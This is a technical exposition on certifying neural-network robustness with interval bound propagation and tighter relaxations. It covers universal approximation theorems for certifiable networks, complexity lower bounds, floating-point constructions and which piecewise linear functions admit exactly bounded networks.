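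### What the theorem promises

Let $f$ be a continuous function on a closed, bounded set $\Gamma$ of inputs. For every error $\delta > 0$ there is a ReLU network $n$ such that, for every box $B$ in $\Gamma$,

$$[\,l + \delta,\; u - \delta\,] \;\subseteq\; n^\#(B) \;\subseteq\; [\,l - \delta,\; u + \delta\,], \qquad l = \min_{x \in B} f(x), \quad u = \max_{x \in B} f(x).$$

As before, $n^\#(B)$ is the range that IBP returns. The network may depend on the function and the error but not on the box. The same network therefore works for every box, but a smaller error may need a different one.

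A single input is a box of zero width, on which IBP simply evaluates the network. The theorem therefore includes the classical universal approximation theorem, that some network stays within $\delta$ of $f$ at every point. This closeness also gives the left inclusion. The network's output is at most $l + \delta$ at some point in $B$ and at least $u - \delta$ at some point, and because IBP is sound, its interval contains both outputs and everything between them. The only difficult part is the right inclusion, which limits how far the interval can extend beyond $[l, u]$.

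The bounds hold for the network but not necessarily for $f$. Baader and colleagues illustrate the theorem with $f(x) = 3x - x^3$ and an error of 1.6. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function ranges from −2 to 2, and IBP returns −2 to 1.2 for their network. The network never exceeds 1.2 on that interval, although $f$ does.

### Levels, bumps and clipping

A textbook way to approximate a function $f$ of one variable is to put a tent-shaped function at every grid point, multiply each tent by the value of $f$ there, and add them up. IBP gives loose bounds on such a network. If $f$ is the constant 1 and the grid points are the integers, the tents add up to 1 everywhere. But on the interval from 0 to 2, the tents at 0, 1 and 2 each range from 0 to 1, so IBP returns a range of at least 0 to 3 for the sum. A wider interval contains more tents, which makes the error larger.

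Baader and colleagues avoid this by slicing the range of $f$ instead of only its domain. They place levels $\xi_0 < \xi_1 < \dots < \xi_N$ at a spacing of $\delta/2$, from the minimum of $f$ to its maximum. The network is

$$n = \xi_0 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\big(n_0 + n_1 + \dots + n_{N-1}\big),$$

where each $n_k$ acts as a switch for the slice between $\xi_k$ and $\xi_{k+1}$. Its IBP range never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, and

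$$n_k^\#(B) = \begin{cases}[1,1] & \text{if } f \ge \xi_{k+2} \text{ on all of } B,\\ [0,0] & \text{if } f \le \xi_{k-1} \text{ on all of } B.\end{cases}$$

Given such switches, the error bound follows from counting levels. Suppose the minimum $l$ of $f$ on $B$ lies between $\xi_p$ and $\xi_{p+1}$. The switches numbered 0 to $p-2$ are then exactly 1, so IBP's lower bound is at least $\xi_{p-1}$, which is at most two levels, or $\delta$, below $l$. Counting from the top in the same way shows that the upper bound exceeds $u$ by at most $\delta$. On a large box, many switches between $l$ and $u$ have the range 0 to 1, which is correct because $f$ crosses those levels on the box. IBP's error can come only from the few slices next to $l$ and $u$, however large the box is.

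Each switch is a sum of *bumps*. Each bump equals 1 on a rectangle whose corners lie on a grid and falls to 0 before the next grid points. The grid is fine enough that $f$ changes by at most $\delta/2$ between neighboring grid points. For each slice, the construction includes a bump for every grid rectangle that tightly encloses some box on which $f$ is at least $\xi_{k+2}$.

These rectangles can have any size because single grid cells alone would not be enough. If a box covers two cells, each cell's bump falls to 0 somewhere in the other cell, so IBP's lower bound for the sum of the two bumps is 0. But the bump for the two-cell rectangle is 1 on the whole box.

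Overlapping bumps can add up to more than 1, so the switch clips their sum $t$ with $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t)$, which equals $\min(t, 1)$. If one bump is exactly 1 on a box, the others can only add to it, so the clipped range is exactly 1. Clipping adds no imprecision to IBP's bounds because it is a non-decreasing function of one number.

Here is one way to build a bump for the rectangle with sides $[a_i, b_i]$ and grid spacing $h$:

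$$\varphi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \frac1h \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i - x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - b_i)\big]\Big).$$

On a box inside the rectangle, all the inner ReLUs are 0, and IBP returns exactly 1. If a box lies at least $h$ outside the rectangle in some coordinate, one inner ReLU is at least $h$ on the whole box, and IBP returns exactly 0. On any other box, IBP returns a range between 0 and 1.

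The bump of Baader and colleagues is more complicated. It takes the minimum of $2m$ numbers, two per coordinate, with a tree of small networks that compute

$$\min(s, t) = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)\big].$$

IBP is imprecise on this formula. When the ranges of $s$ and $t$ overlap, its upper bound for the minimum is the average of their upper bounds, although the smaller one would be valid. If one number in the tree is very low and the others can be as high as 1, every step of the tree can halve the distance between the upper bound and 1. After enough steps, IBP could no longer prove that the input is outside the rectangle. Baader and colleagues compensate by making the sides of the bump steeper by a factor of $2^{\lceil \log_2 2m \rceil + 1}$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the factor is 4,096.

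### Other activations and smaller bumps

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to activations that they call *squashable*. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at two different finite values, one on the left and one on the right. It also qualifies if a small network made of copies of it has these properties. Sigmoid and tanh qualify directly. ReLU grows without limit, but

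$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big)$$

is 0 up to $x = -1$, rises to 1 at $x = 0$ and stays there. The same formula works for softplus and ELU, two smoother relatives of ReLU. No polynomial activation qualifies, because a network built from it computes a polynomial, and a polynomial never levels off unless it is constant.

A squashed activation becomes almost a step function when its input is multiplied by a large number. The difference of two such steps indicates whether one coordinate lies in its range, and a further step, applied to the sum of these differences over all coordinates, indicates whether they all do. This gives a bump without a tree of minimums. For a squashed activation, the complete network has three hidden layers regardless of the number of inputs: one for the coordinates, one for the bumps and one for the switches.

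A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so every step leaves a small error $\theta$. Wang and colleagues make room for this error by placing the levels $\delta/3$ apart instead of $\delta/2$, and they choose $\theta$ below $1/(4N)$, where $N$ is the number of grid rectangles. A sigmoid approaches its limits exponentially fast, so even with $10^{374}$ rectangles, an input of about 863 brings the error below this bound.

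For ReLU networks, the bumps compare as follows. The last column gives the number of ReLUs in one bump for an MNIST image.

| Bump | ReLUs for $m$ inputs | Hidden layers | ReLUs for 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baader and colleagues | $10m - 3$ | about $3 + \log_2 m$ | 7,837 |
| Wang and colleagues | $4m + 2$ | 4 | 3,138 |
| The formula for $\varphi$ above | $2m + 1$ | 2 | 1,569 |

(Baader and colleagues themselves state $6m - 1$ for their bump, but that counts two ReLUs for each minimum, and their formula has four. The table uses Wang and colleagues' count.)

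Saving ReLUs within a bump makes little difference, because the number of bumps is what makes the construction impractical. If the grid divides each side of the input region into $M$ cells, there are

$$\left(\frac{M(M+1)}{2}\right)^{m}$$

rectangles. For an MNIST image and only two cells per pixel, this is $3^{784}$, or about $10^{374}$. A particular function needs only the rectangles on which it is high enough, and many of those are redundant, but neither paper gives a general way to keep the number small.

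### Can a cleverer construction stay small?

Certifiable networks probably cannot approximate every continuous function. Wang and colleagues study the problem of computing a network's minimum and maximum output to within $\delta$, when its inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. For $\delta = \tfrac12$ the problem is trivial, because ½ is an acceptable answer for both. For any smaller $\delta$ it is NP-hard and coNP-hard, so even a rough answer is hard to compute if it must be more accurate than this.

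The proof again encodes a logical formula as a network, with one input for each variable. For each of the formula's $k$ clauses, steep activations produce a positive number no larger than $1/k$ if at least one of the clause's conditions holds, and at most −1 if none does. A single failed clause therefore makes the total negative. A final activation stretches the difference between positive and negative totals until it fills most of the output range. The network's maximum is above $\tfrac12 + \delta$ if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most $\tfrac12 - \delta$ if none does.

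Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can turn every network into one whose IBP bounds are within $\delta$ of the original's true range, even when the original network is available and already robust. If one existed, running IBP once on the new network would decide the formula.

A small certifiable network could still exist but be hard to find. A variation on the encoding makes this unlikely too. The network gets extra inputs that switch individual clauses on and off. A box can select a formula by fixing these inputs, while letting the variables range from 0 to 1. If a single network had IBP bounds within $\delta$ on all boxes, those bounds would decide whether each formula of a given length is satisfiable. If such networks always had polynomial size, including the digits of their weights, polynomial-size circuits could solve every NP problem, which few complexity theorists believe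 is possible. So for some functions that small networks compute, every certifiable approximation is probably very large.

Baader and colleagues conclude from their theorem that for any accurate network there is another equally accurate network that IBP can certify as well as a complete verifier certifies the original, up to the error $\delta$. If training does not find it, they write, either the network lacked capacity or the optimizer failed. That is correct, but a network with enough capacity may be too large for anyone to build.

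### The three points again

Mirman and colleagues proved that there is no ReLU network that IBP can certify at the points −2, 0 and 2, with labels −, + and −, for every radius below 1. This result is compatible with the approximation theorem, although the two appear to conflict. A calculation with the target $f(x) = 1 - |x|$ shows how both can be true.

Choose a radius $\nu$ below 1. Within distance $\nu$ of 0, the target is at least $1 - \nu$. Within distance $\nu$ of −2 or 2, it is at most $-(1 - \nu)$. Take a network from the approximation theorem with error $\delta < 1 - \nu$. Then

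$$\text{lower bound around } 0 \;\ge\; 1 - \nu - \delta \;>\; 0, \qquad \text{upper bound around} \pm 2 \;\le\; -(1 - \nu) + \delta \;<\; 0.$$

IBP certifies all three points at radius $\nu$, and so at every smaller radius too.

As $\nu$ approaches 1, the allowed error $1 - \nu$ shrinks to zero, so covering all radii at once with this argument would require an error smaller than every positive number. The approximation theorem guarantees a network only for a positive error fixed in advance.

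Wang and colleagues prove the general version of this calculation. Suppose a continuous classifier is robust within a given radius of each of finitely many points, and its output never equals the decision threshold in these balls. Because the balls are closed and bounded, the distance between the output and the threshold has a positive minimum over all of them. Approximating the classifier with an error below that minimum gives a network that IBP can certify at all the points. The proof does not extend to all radii below 1 at once, because the balls around 0 then fill the open interval $(-1, 1)$, where $1 - |x|$ is positive but comes arbitrarily close to 0 and so has no minimum.

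Wang and colleagues' extension to several classes needs a small correction. They keep the output of the winning class and set the other outputs to 0. The resulting function jumps wherever the winning class changes, although they state that it is continuous. One can instead approximate each output minus the largest of the others. These differences are continuous, and on every ball the difference for the correct class is positive and the rest are negative.

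### How fast do the networks grow?

For the three points, a very small network does the job at any fixed radius:

$$g_\nu(x) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \nu) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - \nu)}{1 - \nu}.$$

When $\nu = 0$, this is the familiar network for $1 - |x|$. On the interval from $-\nu$ to $\nu$, both ReLUs output 0, so IBP returns exactly 1. Within distance $\nu$ of 2, the first ReLU is at least $2 - 2\nu$, so IBP's upper bound is −1. The same bound holds around −2 by symmetry.

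It is easy to find where $g_\nu$ fails. On the interval from $-r$ to $r$, with $r$ above $\nu$, IBP lets both ReLUs reach $r - \nu$ at once, and its lower bound is

$$1 - \frac{2(r - \nu)}{1 - \nu}.$$

This reaches 0 at $r = (1 + \nu)/2$, halfway between $\nu$ and 1. Certification therefore fails at radius 0.95 for the network built for radius 0.9, and at 0.995 for the one built for 0.99. Yet all of these networks are robust at every radius below 1, since $g_\nu(x)$ is positive exactly when $|x| < 1$.

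The network $g_\nu$ has the same number of neurons for every $\nu$, but its slope is $1/(1-\nu)$. Any classifier whose outputs are at least $c$ in absolute value on all three balls must fall by at least $2c$ between $\nu$ and $2 - \nu$, so its average slope there must be at least $c/(1 - \nu)$. The slope can stay at 1 if outputs as small as $1 - \nu$ are acceptable.

The general construction is far more wasteful. To approximate $1 - |x|$ on the interval from −3 to 3 with an error just under 0.1, it spaces both the levels and the grid points about 0.05 apart, which gives 60 slices. Baader and colleagues include a bump for every suitable grid interval, which takes roughly 135,000 bumps. But the inputs on which this function exceeds a level form a single interval, so each slice needs at most one bump, for its largest suitable grid interval, and the top two slices need none.

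| Radius $\nu$ | Error must be below | Bumps, all intervals | Bumps, one per slice | Slope of $g_\nu$ (two ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 135,000 | 58 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 143 million | 598 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 144 billion | 5,998 | 1,000 |

Reducing the error by a factor of ten multiplies the number of bumps by about a thousand in the original construction and by ten in the trimmed one. These counts are for a single input, and the exponent $m$ in the number of rectangles makes them much larger for images.

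### Why one hidden layer is not enough

The network $g_\nu$ shows that one hidden layer is enough for the three points at a fixed radius, but approximating every continuous function requires at least two. The previous section showed that no one-hidden-layer ReLU network can approximate a zigzag between −1 and 1 and remain certifiable with IBP once the zigzag has enough turns. In the constructions above, extra layers make it possible to switch a bump off.

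Consider a bump that rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, stays at 1 until $x = 2$, and returns to 0 at $x = 3$. With one hidden layer it is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3).$$

On the interval from 4 to 5 the four slopes cancel and the bump is 0. But all four ReLUs are still active there, and IBP, which cannot see the cancellation, returns −2 to 2. Every bump on the left adds an error like this to every box on its right. The formula for $\varphi$ gives the same bump with two hidden layers:

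$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)\big).$$

On the interval from 4 to 5, one inner ReLU is 0 and the other is between 2 and 3. The argument of the outer ReLU is then between −2 and −1, so IBP returns exactly 0. A bump for which IBP returns exactly 0 adds no error, so the network can have as many of these bumps as it needs.

### Exact bounds in floating-point arithmetic

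Everything so far assumes real numbers, but a computer can store only finitely many. In half precision, a 16-bit format, 30,721 numbers lie between −1 and 1. Hwang and colleagues studied networks that compute entirely with such numbers, rounding the result of every addition and multiplication.

Let $f$ be any function of $d$ real inputs, continuous or not, and let $\hat f$ be the function that rounds its values to the nearest floating-point number. Their theorem says that some floating-point network $n$ satisfies

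$$n^\#(B) = \big[\min_{x \in B} \hat f(x),\; \max_{x \in B} \hat f(x)\big]$$

for every box $B$ of floating-point inputs between −1 and 1. There is no $\delta$ in this statement. The bounds are exact on all boxes at once, which is impossible over the reals even for $1 - |x|$. The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU and several other activations, in half, single and double precision.

Having only finitely many inputs removes the obstruction that exists over the reals. If the three points are scaled to −½, 0 and ½, the radii must stay below ¼. In half precision the largest number below ¼ is $\tfrac14 - 2^{-13}$, and a network that passes at this radius passes at all smaller ones. The impossibility proof used continuity to force the output to be 0 where the regions meet, but a function on floating-point numbers can jump from positive to negative between two neighbors without being 0. IBP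 still fails on some interval over the reals, but the ends of that interval may fall between neighboring floating-point numbers, so no query can specify it.

The construction with levels and bumps also shows this, even if the network computes with exact real arithmetic. Suppose the inputs come from a finite grid, and use one slice for each value that the function takes. Every query box is then a grid rectangle. If the function reaches a level on the whole box, the box has its own bump in that slice, and the switch is exactly 1. If the function reaches the level nowhere on the box, every bump is 0 there. If it reaches the level on only part of the box, the switch takes both values, so the range from 0 to 1 is correct. Adding up the slices gives the exact minimum and maximum.

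Hwang and colleagues follow the same outline, but they cannot reuse the real-valued networks unchanged, because rounding can make their outputs wrong. For example, in single precision with $s = 1$ and $t = 2^{-26}$, both $1 + t$ and $1 - t$ round to 1, so the formula for $\min(s, t)$ returns 0 instead of $t$. The construction of Wang and colleagues has a different problem, since it multiplies by numbers that may be too large for the format.

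Rounding also makes it possible to build a step function from two additions, which real arithmetic does not allow. Single-precision numbers just above $2^{24}$ are 2 apart, so adding $2^{24}$ to a number $x$ between 0 and 2 and then subtracting it again gives 0 if $x \le 1$ and 2 if $x > 1$. This is why the theorem holds even for the identity activation, $\sigma(x) = x$. A network with that activation can only compute affine functions over the reals, but rounding makes its affine layers not quite affine over floating-point numbers. Hwang and colleagues use rounding in this way to collapse all inputs below a threshold to one value and all inputs above it to another.

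They also rely on rounding to sum the outputs for a huge number of boxes. In single precision, a running total that starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 1 stops growing at $2^{24}$, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$. With suitable weights, a sum of any number of terms stays finite.

Exactness depends on how the arithmetic rounds and the order in which it adds. Hwang and colleagues' interval analysis rounds each bound to the nearest floating-point number, as the network does. Interval software more often rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the result also covers exact arithmetic. On the step function above, that convention would give a range of 0 to 2 even for the single input $x = \tfrac12$. The theorem also fixes the order of the additions, since floating-point sums depend on it. Hardware that adds in another order could change what the network computes.

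The real-valued theorem covers some activations that no floating-point theorem can. For example, an activation that stays constant up to the largest floating-point number and rises only beyond it is squashable, so the real-valued theorem applies. In floating-point arithmetic, inputs never get large enough for this activation to rise, so no approximation theorem can hold.

The floating-point theorem implies that any robust classifier on floating-point inputs has a counterpart that makes the same predictions and that IBP can certify. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the expressiveness of provably robust floating-point networks has no fundamental limit. This is true if we ignore network size, but their construction is very large. For each output value, it contains a separate part for every box on which the function reaches that value. There are about 472 million boxes with one half-precision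 input and about $10^{6800}$ with 784 inputs.

Such a network is more like a lookup table than anything training produces. The theorem would hold even if every possible image had a random label, so it does not show whether a network of ordinary size can learn a task and have tight bounds. It also does not make IBP tighter on existing networks. In half precision, IBP still fails to certify $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ around 0 at radius ½, just as it fails over the reals.

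## Which functions have a network that tighter relaxations bound exactly?

IBP can come as close as we like to the true range of any continuous function, but over the real numbers it can't be exact for a function of one variable that both rises and falls. Tighter relaxations can be exact for more functions. For each relaxation, Baader and colleagues worked out which CPWL functions have a single network whose analysis is precise, meaning exact on every box. The network may have any finite number of ReLUs, and its connections may skip layers.

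| Relaxation | All CPWL | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One variable** | | | | |
| IBP | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepPoly, lower slope always 0 | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepPoly, lower slope always 1 | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triangle | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint relaxation of a whole layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Several variables** | | | | |
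| Triangle | No | No | No | No |

"Yes" means that every function in the class has such a network, and "No" means that at least one function doesn't. The last row also covers IBP and DeepPoly, because neither is ever tighter than the triangle relaxation.

### Monotone functions of one variable

IBP loses precision when it adds terms that reach their extremes at different inputs. For example, $\min(x, 1) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ ranges from 0 to 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 2. IBP bounds the first term between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so its bounds for the difference are −1 and 2.

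We can avoid this by nesting the two ReLUs. For a step that rises from 0 to a height $\beta$ between $x = a$ and $x = b$, Baader and colleagues use

$$\phi(x) = \beta - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\beta - \frac{\beta}{b - a}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - a)\Big).$$

The inner ReLU removes everything below 0, and the outer ReLU removes everything above $\beta$. IBP is exact on each operation because each is a monotone function of a single number. With $a = 0$ and $b = \beta = 1$, the step equals $\min(x, 1)$ for non-negative $x$. When $x$ ranges from 0 to 2, the inner ReLU ranges from 0 to 2, the outer ReLU's argument from −1 to 1, and the output from 0 to 1.

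An increasing CPWL function with $n$ pieces is its starting value plus one such step for each piece. On the interval from $l$ to $u$, every step is lowest at $l$ and highest at $u$. IBP adds the lowest values and the highest values separately, which gives exactly $f(l)$ and $f(u)$. The whole network has two hidden layers and $2n$ ReLUs. For a decreasing function, we negate the output.

### Convex functions of one variable

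A convex CPWL function with $n$ pieces needs only one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = b + cx + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \gamma_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(x - x_i)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of the $i$-th kink and $\gamma_i > 0$ is the increase in slope there. Each ReLU can be active to the right of its kink (plus sign) or to the left (minus sign). Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = t + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, switching the active side of one ReLU changes only $b$ and $c$.

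The triangle relaxation is exact for every choice of directions. On an interval, it keeps each ReLU's output between the ReLU's graph and the chord joining the graph's ends. All the $\gamma_i$ are positive, so the sum of the terms lies between the graph of $f$ and the chord of $f$. The lowest point of this region is on the graph, and the highest is at an end of the interval, where the chord and the graph meet, so $f$ attains both bounds.

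DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per ReLU, so the directions matter. The table shows the bounds for three encodings of $\lvert x \rvert$ on $[-1, 1]$, where the true range is $[0, 1]$.

| Encoding | IBP | DeepPoly, slope 0 | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $-x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | −1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | −1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

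DeepPoly's lower bound with slope 0 replaces each unstable ReLU with 0. In the last two encodings, this leaves a line that falls to −1 at one end of the interval. To prevent this, every ReLU has to open away from the minimum of $f$. If the minimum is a single point, as for $\lvert x \rvert$, two ReLUs must start there and open in opposite directions.

Baader and colleagues prove that DeepPoly with slope 0 precisely analyzes only one network of this one-layer form, written without the separate term $cx$. The triangle relaxation is precise for all $2^{n-1}$ choices of direction, which gives 1,024 networks for a function with 11 pieces.

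The same functions have a network that DeepPoly bounds exactly whether the lower line for each ReLU has slope 0 or slope 1. Replacing each $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ with $v + \mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$ swaps the two lower lines, so any network that is bounded exactly with one slope gives a network that is bounded exactly with the other.

These results assume a fixed slope, but Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to pick the slope that minimizes the area between the lines. With this rule, DeepPoly isn't exact even on the first encoding in the table. On the interval from −1 to 2, it uses slope 1 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and slope 0 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The lower bound on the sum is then $x$, which falls to −1, although $\lvert x \rvert$ is never negative.

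### Functions that turn more than once

Some slope changes of a function that is neither convex nor concave are negative, and adding triangles no longer gives the convex hull of the sum. Consider the zigzag

$$f(x) = x - 2r_1 + 2r_2, \qquad r_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

On the interval from −1 to 2, the function rises from −1 to 0, falls back to −1, and rises to 0 again. The triangle relaxation bounds it between −5/3 and 2/3. The upper bound comes from $x = 0$, where the relaxation allows $r_1 = 0$ and $r_2 = \tfrac13$.

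A joint relaxation of both ReLUs excludes this combination. On the interval, $r_1$ is always at least $2r_2$, and $2r_1$ is never more than $1 + x + r_2$. Together with $r_1 \ge x$ and $r_2 \ge 0$, these inequalities give

$$f = (x - r_1) + (2r_2 - r_1) \le 0, \qquad f \ge x - (1 + x + r_2) + 2r_2 = -1 + r_2 \ge -1.$$

Every continuous piecewise linear (CPWL) function of one variable has a network that can be bounded exactly, because one hidden layer is enough to compute the function, and relaxing all the neurons in that layer together adds no error.

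With a single input, the joint relaxation is small. As $x$ moves along the interval, $x$ and the $n - 1$ ReLU outputs trace a path with $n$ straight pieces and $n + 1$ corners in $n$-dimensional space. The hull of these corners is a simplex, which $n + 1$ inequalities describe (four for the zigzag).

It still appears to be open whether every CPWL function of one variable has some deeper network that DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Mao and colleagues later wrote that single-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds only for CPWL functions of one variable. They cite Baader and colleagues, whose theorems cover only the monotone and convex functions in that class.

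We can narrow the gap for the triangle relaxation by combining the constructions above. Suppose $f$ falls to a minimum $m$ and then rises, but isn't necessarily convex. Let $\psi(x)$ be $f(x) - m$ to the right of the minimum and $-(f(x) - m)$ to the left. This function never decreases, so we can build it from steps with exact IBP bounds. Then

$$f(x) = m + \mathrm{ReLU}(\psi(x)) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-\psi(x)).$$

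The triangle relaxation gives the exact range of $\psi$ and is exact for the absolute value, so it is exact for $f$ too. For instance, $\min(\lvert x \rvert, 1)$ has concave kinks at −1 and 1 and a convex one at 0. Clipping $x$ to the range from −1 to 1 and then taking the absolute value gives an exact network for it. The same construction works for functions with a single peak after a change of sign. The open cases are therefore functions that change direction at least twice, like the zigzag.

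### Why every network for the maximum fails

With two variables, the triangle relaxation fails on the maximum of $x$ and $y$, even though its exact range is easy to find. The maximum never decreases when either input increases, so over a box it is lowest at the lower left corner and highest at the upper right. Evaluating it at those two corners gives the exact range. Two corners are also enough for any other function that is monotone in every input.

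The network $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ computes the maximum of $x$ and $y$. On the unit square, its triangle upper bound is 3/2, while the true maximum is 1. Adding an outer ReLU makes the bound exact on that square but not on smaller ones. Baader and colleagues prove that every finite ReLU network for the maximum has an inexact bound on some box, by finding a place where the network behaves like $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$.

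The first step of the proof is to find a point on the diagonal $x = y$ with a small square around it in which no neuron has a kink except on the diagonal. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions, and within each region every neuron is an affine function of $x$ and $y$. Some of the boundaries between regions run along the diagonal. The others meet it at only finitely many points, so a small enough square around any other point on the diagonal avoids them.

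Now consider the pre-activation of any ReLU at the chosen point:

- If it isn't 0, we shrink the square until the ReLU is stable. The triangle relaxation will recognize this, because its bounds approach the true value as the box shrinks to a point.
- If it is 0, we can choose the point so that it is also 0 along the whole diagonal within the square. The pre-activation then depends only on the difference $z = x - y$.

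So inside the square, every ReLU that can switch does so on the diagonal.

The next step reduces the depth. Any weighted sum of ReLUs that switch at $z = 0$ is equal to a linear term plus a multiple of one ReLU:

$$\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i z) = \gamma z + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad \gamma = \sum_{w_i < 0} a_i w_i, \quad \alpha = \sum_{w_i > 0} a_i w_i - \gamma.$$

Applying another ReLU gives an expression of the same form:

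$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\gamma z + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\big) = \gamma' z + \alpha'\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad \gamma' = -\mathrm{ReLU}(-\gamma), \quad \alpha' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha + \gamma) - \gamma'.$$

For instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z))$ is $-z$ for negative $z$ and $2z$ for positive $z$, which is also $-z + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. These replacements never loosen the triangle's bounds, since the triangle relaxation of a linear term plus one ReLU is already the exact convex hull. Working from the first layer to the last, we can reduce the whole network within the square to

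$$b + w_x x + w_y y + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y).$$

After we shift and rescale the square to the unit square, the values of $\max(x, y)$ determine all the constants. At $x = y = 0$, the output must be 0, so $b = 0$. Where $y$ is larger, the output must be $y$, so $w_x = 0$ and $w_y = 1$. Where $x$ is larger, the output must be $x$, so $\alpha = 1$. This leaves $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, whose triangle bound is 3/2. The original network's bound is at least as loose.

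We can also confirm this without reducing the network, by constructing a point that the relaxation wrongly allows. If the small square has its lower left corner at $(t, t)$ and side $s$, the original network outputs $t + s$ at both $(t + s, t)$ and $(t, t + s)$. Averaging each neuron's values at these two corners gives a point whose input is the centre of the square. This point satisfies every constraint of the relaxation because the constraints are convex.

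We now move the input along the diagonal from the centre to $(t + s, t + s)$, and change each neuron's value by as much as it changes when the network is run along that path. Pre-activations that are 0 on the diagonal stay the same, so the ReLUs that can switch keep their averaged values. All other ReLUs are stable, so their constraints are linear and still hold. The output rises by $s/2$, from $t + s$ to $t + \tfrac32 s$. The relaxation allows this value, but the true maximum on the square is $t + s$.

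The error of $s/2$ shrinks as the square gets smaller, so the theorem is compatible with the approximation theorems, which allow bounds within any chosen error. But the relative error doesn't shrink. For any network that computes the maximum exactly, there are arbitrarily small squares on which the triangle's range is at least 1.5 times as wide as the true range.

### Other functions of several variables

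Baader and colleagues state in their abstract that it is impossible to build precisely analyzable networks for multivariate, convex, monotone CPWL functions. The theorem shows this for the class as a whole, because the class contains the maximum, but not for every function in the class. The triangle relaxation is exact for $x + y$, for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y)$ and for any convex CPWL function of a single weighted sum of the inputs. It is also exact for sums such as $f_1(x) + f_2(y)$ when it is exact for each term, since $x$ and $y$ vary independently on a box.

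The argument with the averaged runs gives a simple test for failure. Suppose that across a kink, one partial derivative grows in absolute value and another shrinks. Then averaging two runs from opposite sides and moving along the kink again produces a value outside the true range on a small cube around the kink, so no finite ReLU network for the function has a precise triangle analysis. The maximum is such a function, because its derivatives change from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ across the diagonal. The derivatives of $\lvert x - y \rvert / 2$ change from $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which leaves their absolute values the same, and this function does have an exact network.

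An image classifier's output depends on hundreds of pixels or more, and its sensitivity to all of them is very unlikely to change in the same direction at every kink. If the direction of change for each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels were an independent coin flip, all 784 would agree at a given kink with probability $2^{-783}$. So the triangle relaxation almost certainly can't exactly bound any network that computes a trained classifier's function, whatever the network's architecture.

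### Rewriting a network for a joint relaxation

Mao and colleagues prove that, for any network $f$ and any convex polytope $X$ of inputs, another ReLU network equals $f$ on $X$ and has exact bounds there under $\mathcal{P}_1$, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. ReLU networks can represent every CPWL function, so each such function has a network that $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds exactly on $X$. Mao and colleagues contrast this with the impossibility result for the maximum.

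The proof clips the output to its true range. If $m$ and $M$ are the exact minimum and maximum of $f$ on $X$, the new network passes the old output $q = f(x)$ through

$$m + \mathrm{ReLU}(q - m) - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - M).$$

This leaves every value between $m$ and $M$ unchanged. $\mathcal{P}_1$ may allow values of $q$ outside that range, but the difference between the two ReLUs is between 0 and $M - m$ for every real $q$. These two bounds are linear inequalities, so they also hold on the convex hull that $\mathcal{P}_1$ uses, and the final output stays between $m$ and $M$.

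The new network has only two more ReLUs per output. But we need to know $m$ and $M$ to build it, and finding them is the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the transformation impractical. They present it as a theorem about which functions have exactly bounded networks.

Even as such a theorem, it promises less than the contrast suggests, because the network may depend on the region $X$. The impossibility result for the maximum requires one network that works on all boxes. With a single fixed region, IBP can be exact too. The triangle relaxation can overshoot on the clipping formula above: if the true range is 0 to 1 and the relaxation allows $q$ to range from −1 to 2, it bounds the clipped output between −1/3 and 4/3. But we can nest the two ReLUs, as in the step function:

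$$M - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(M - m - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - m)\big).$$

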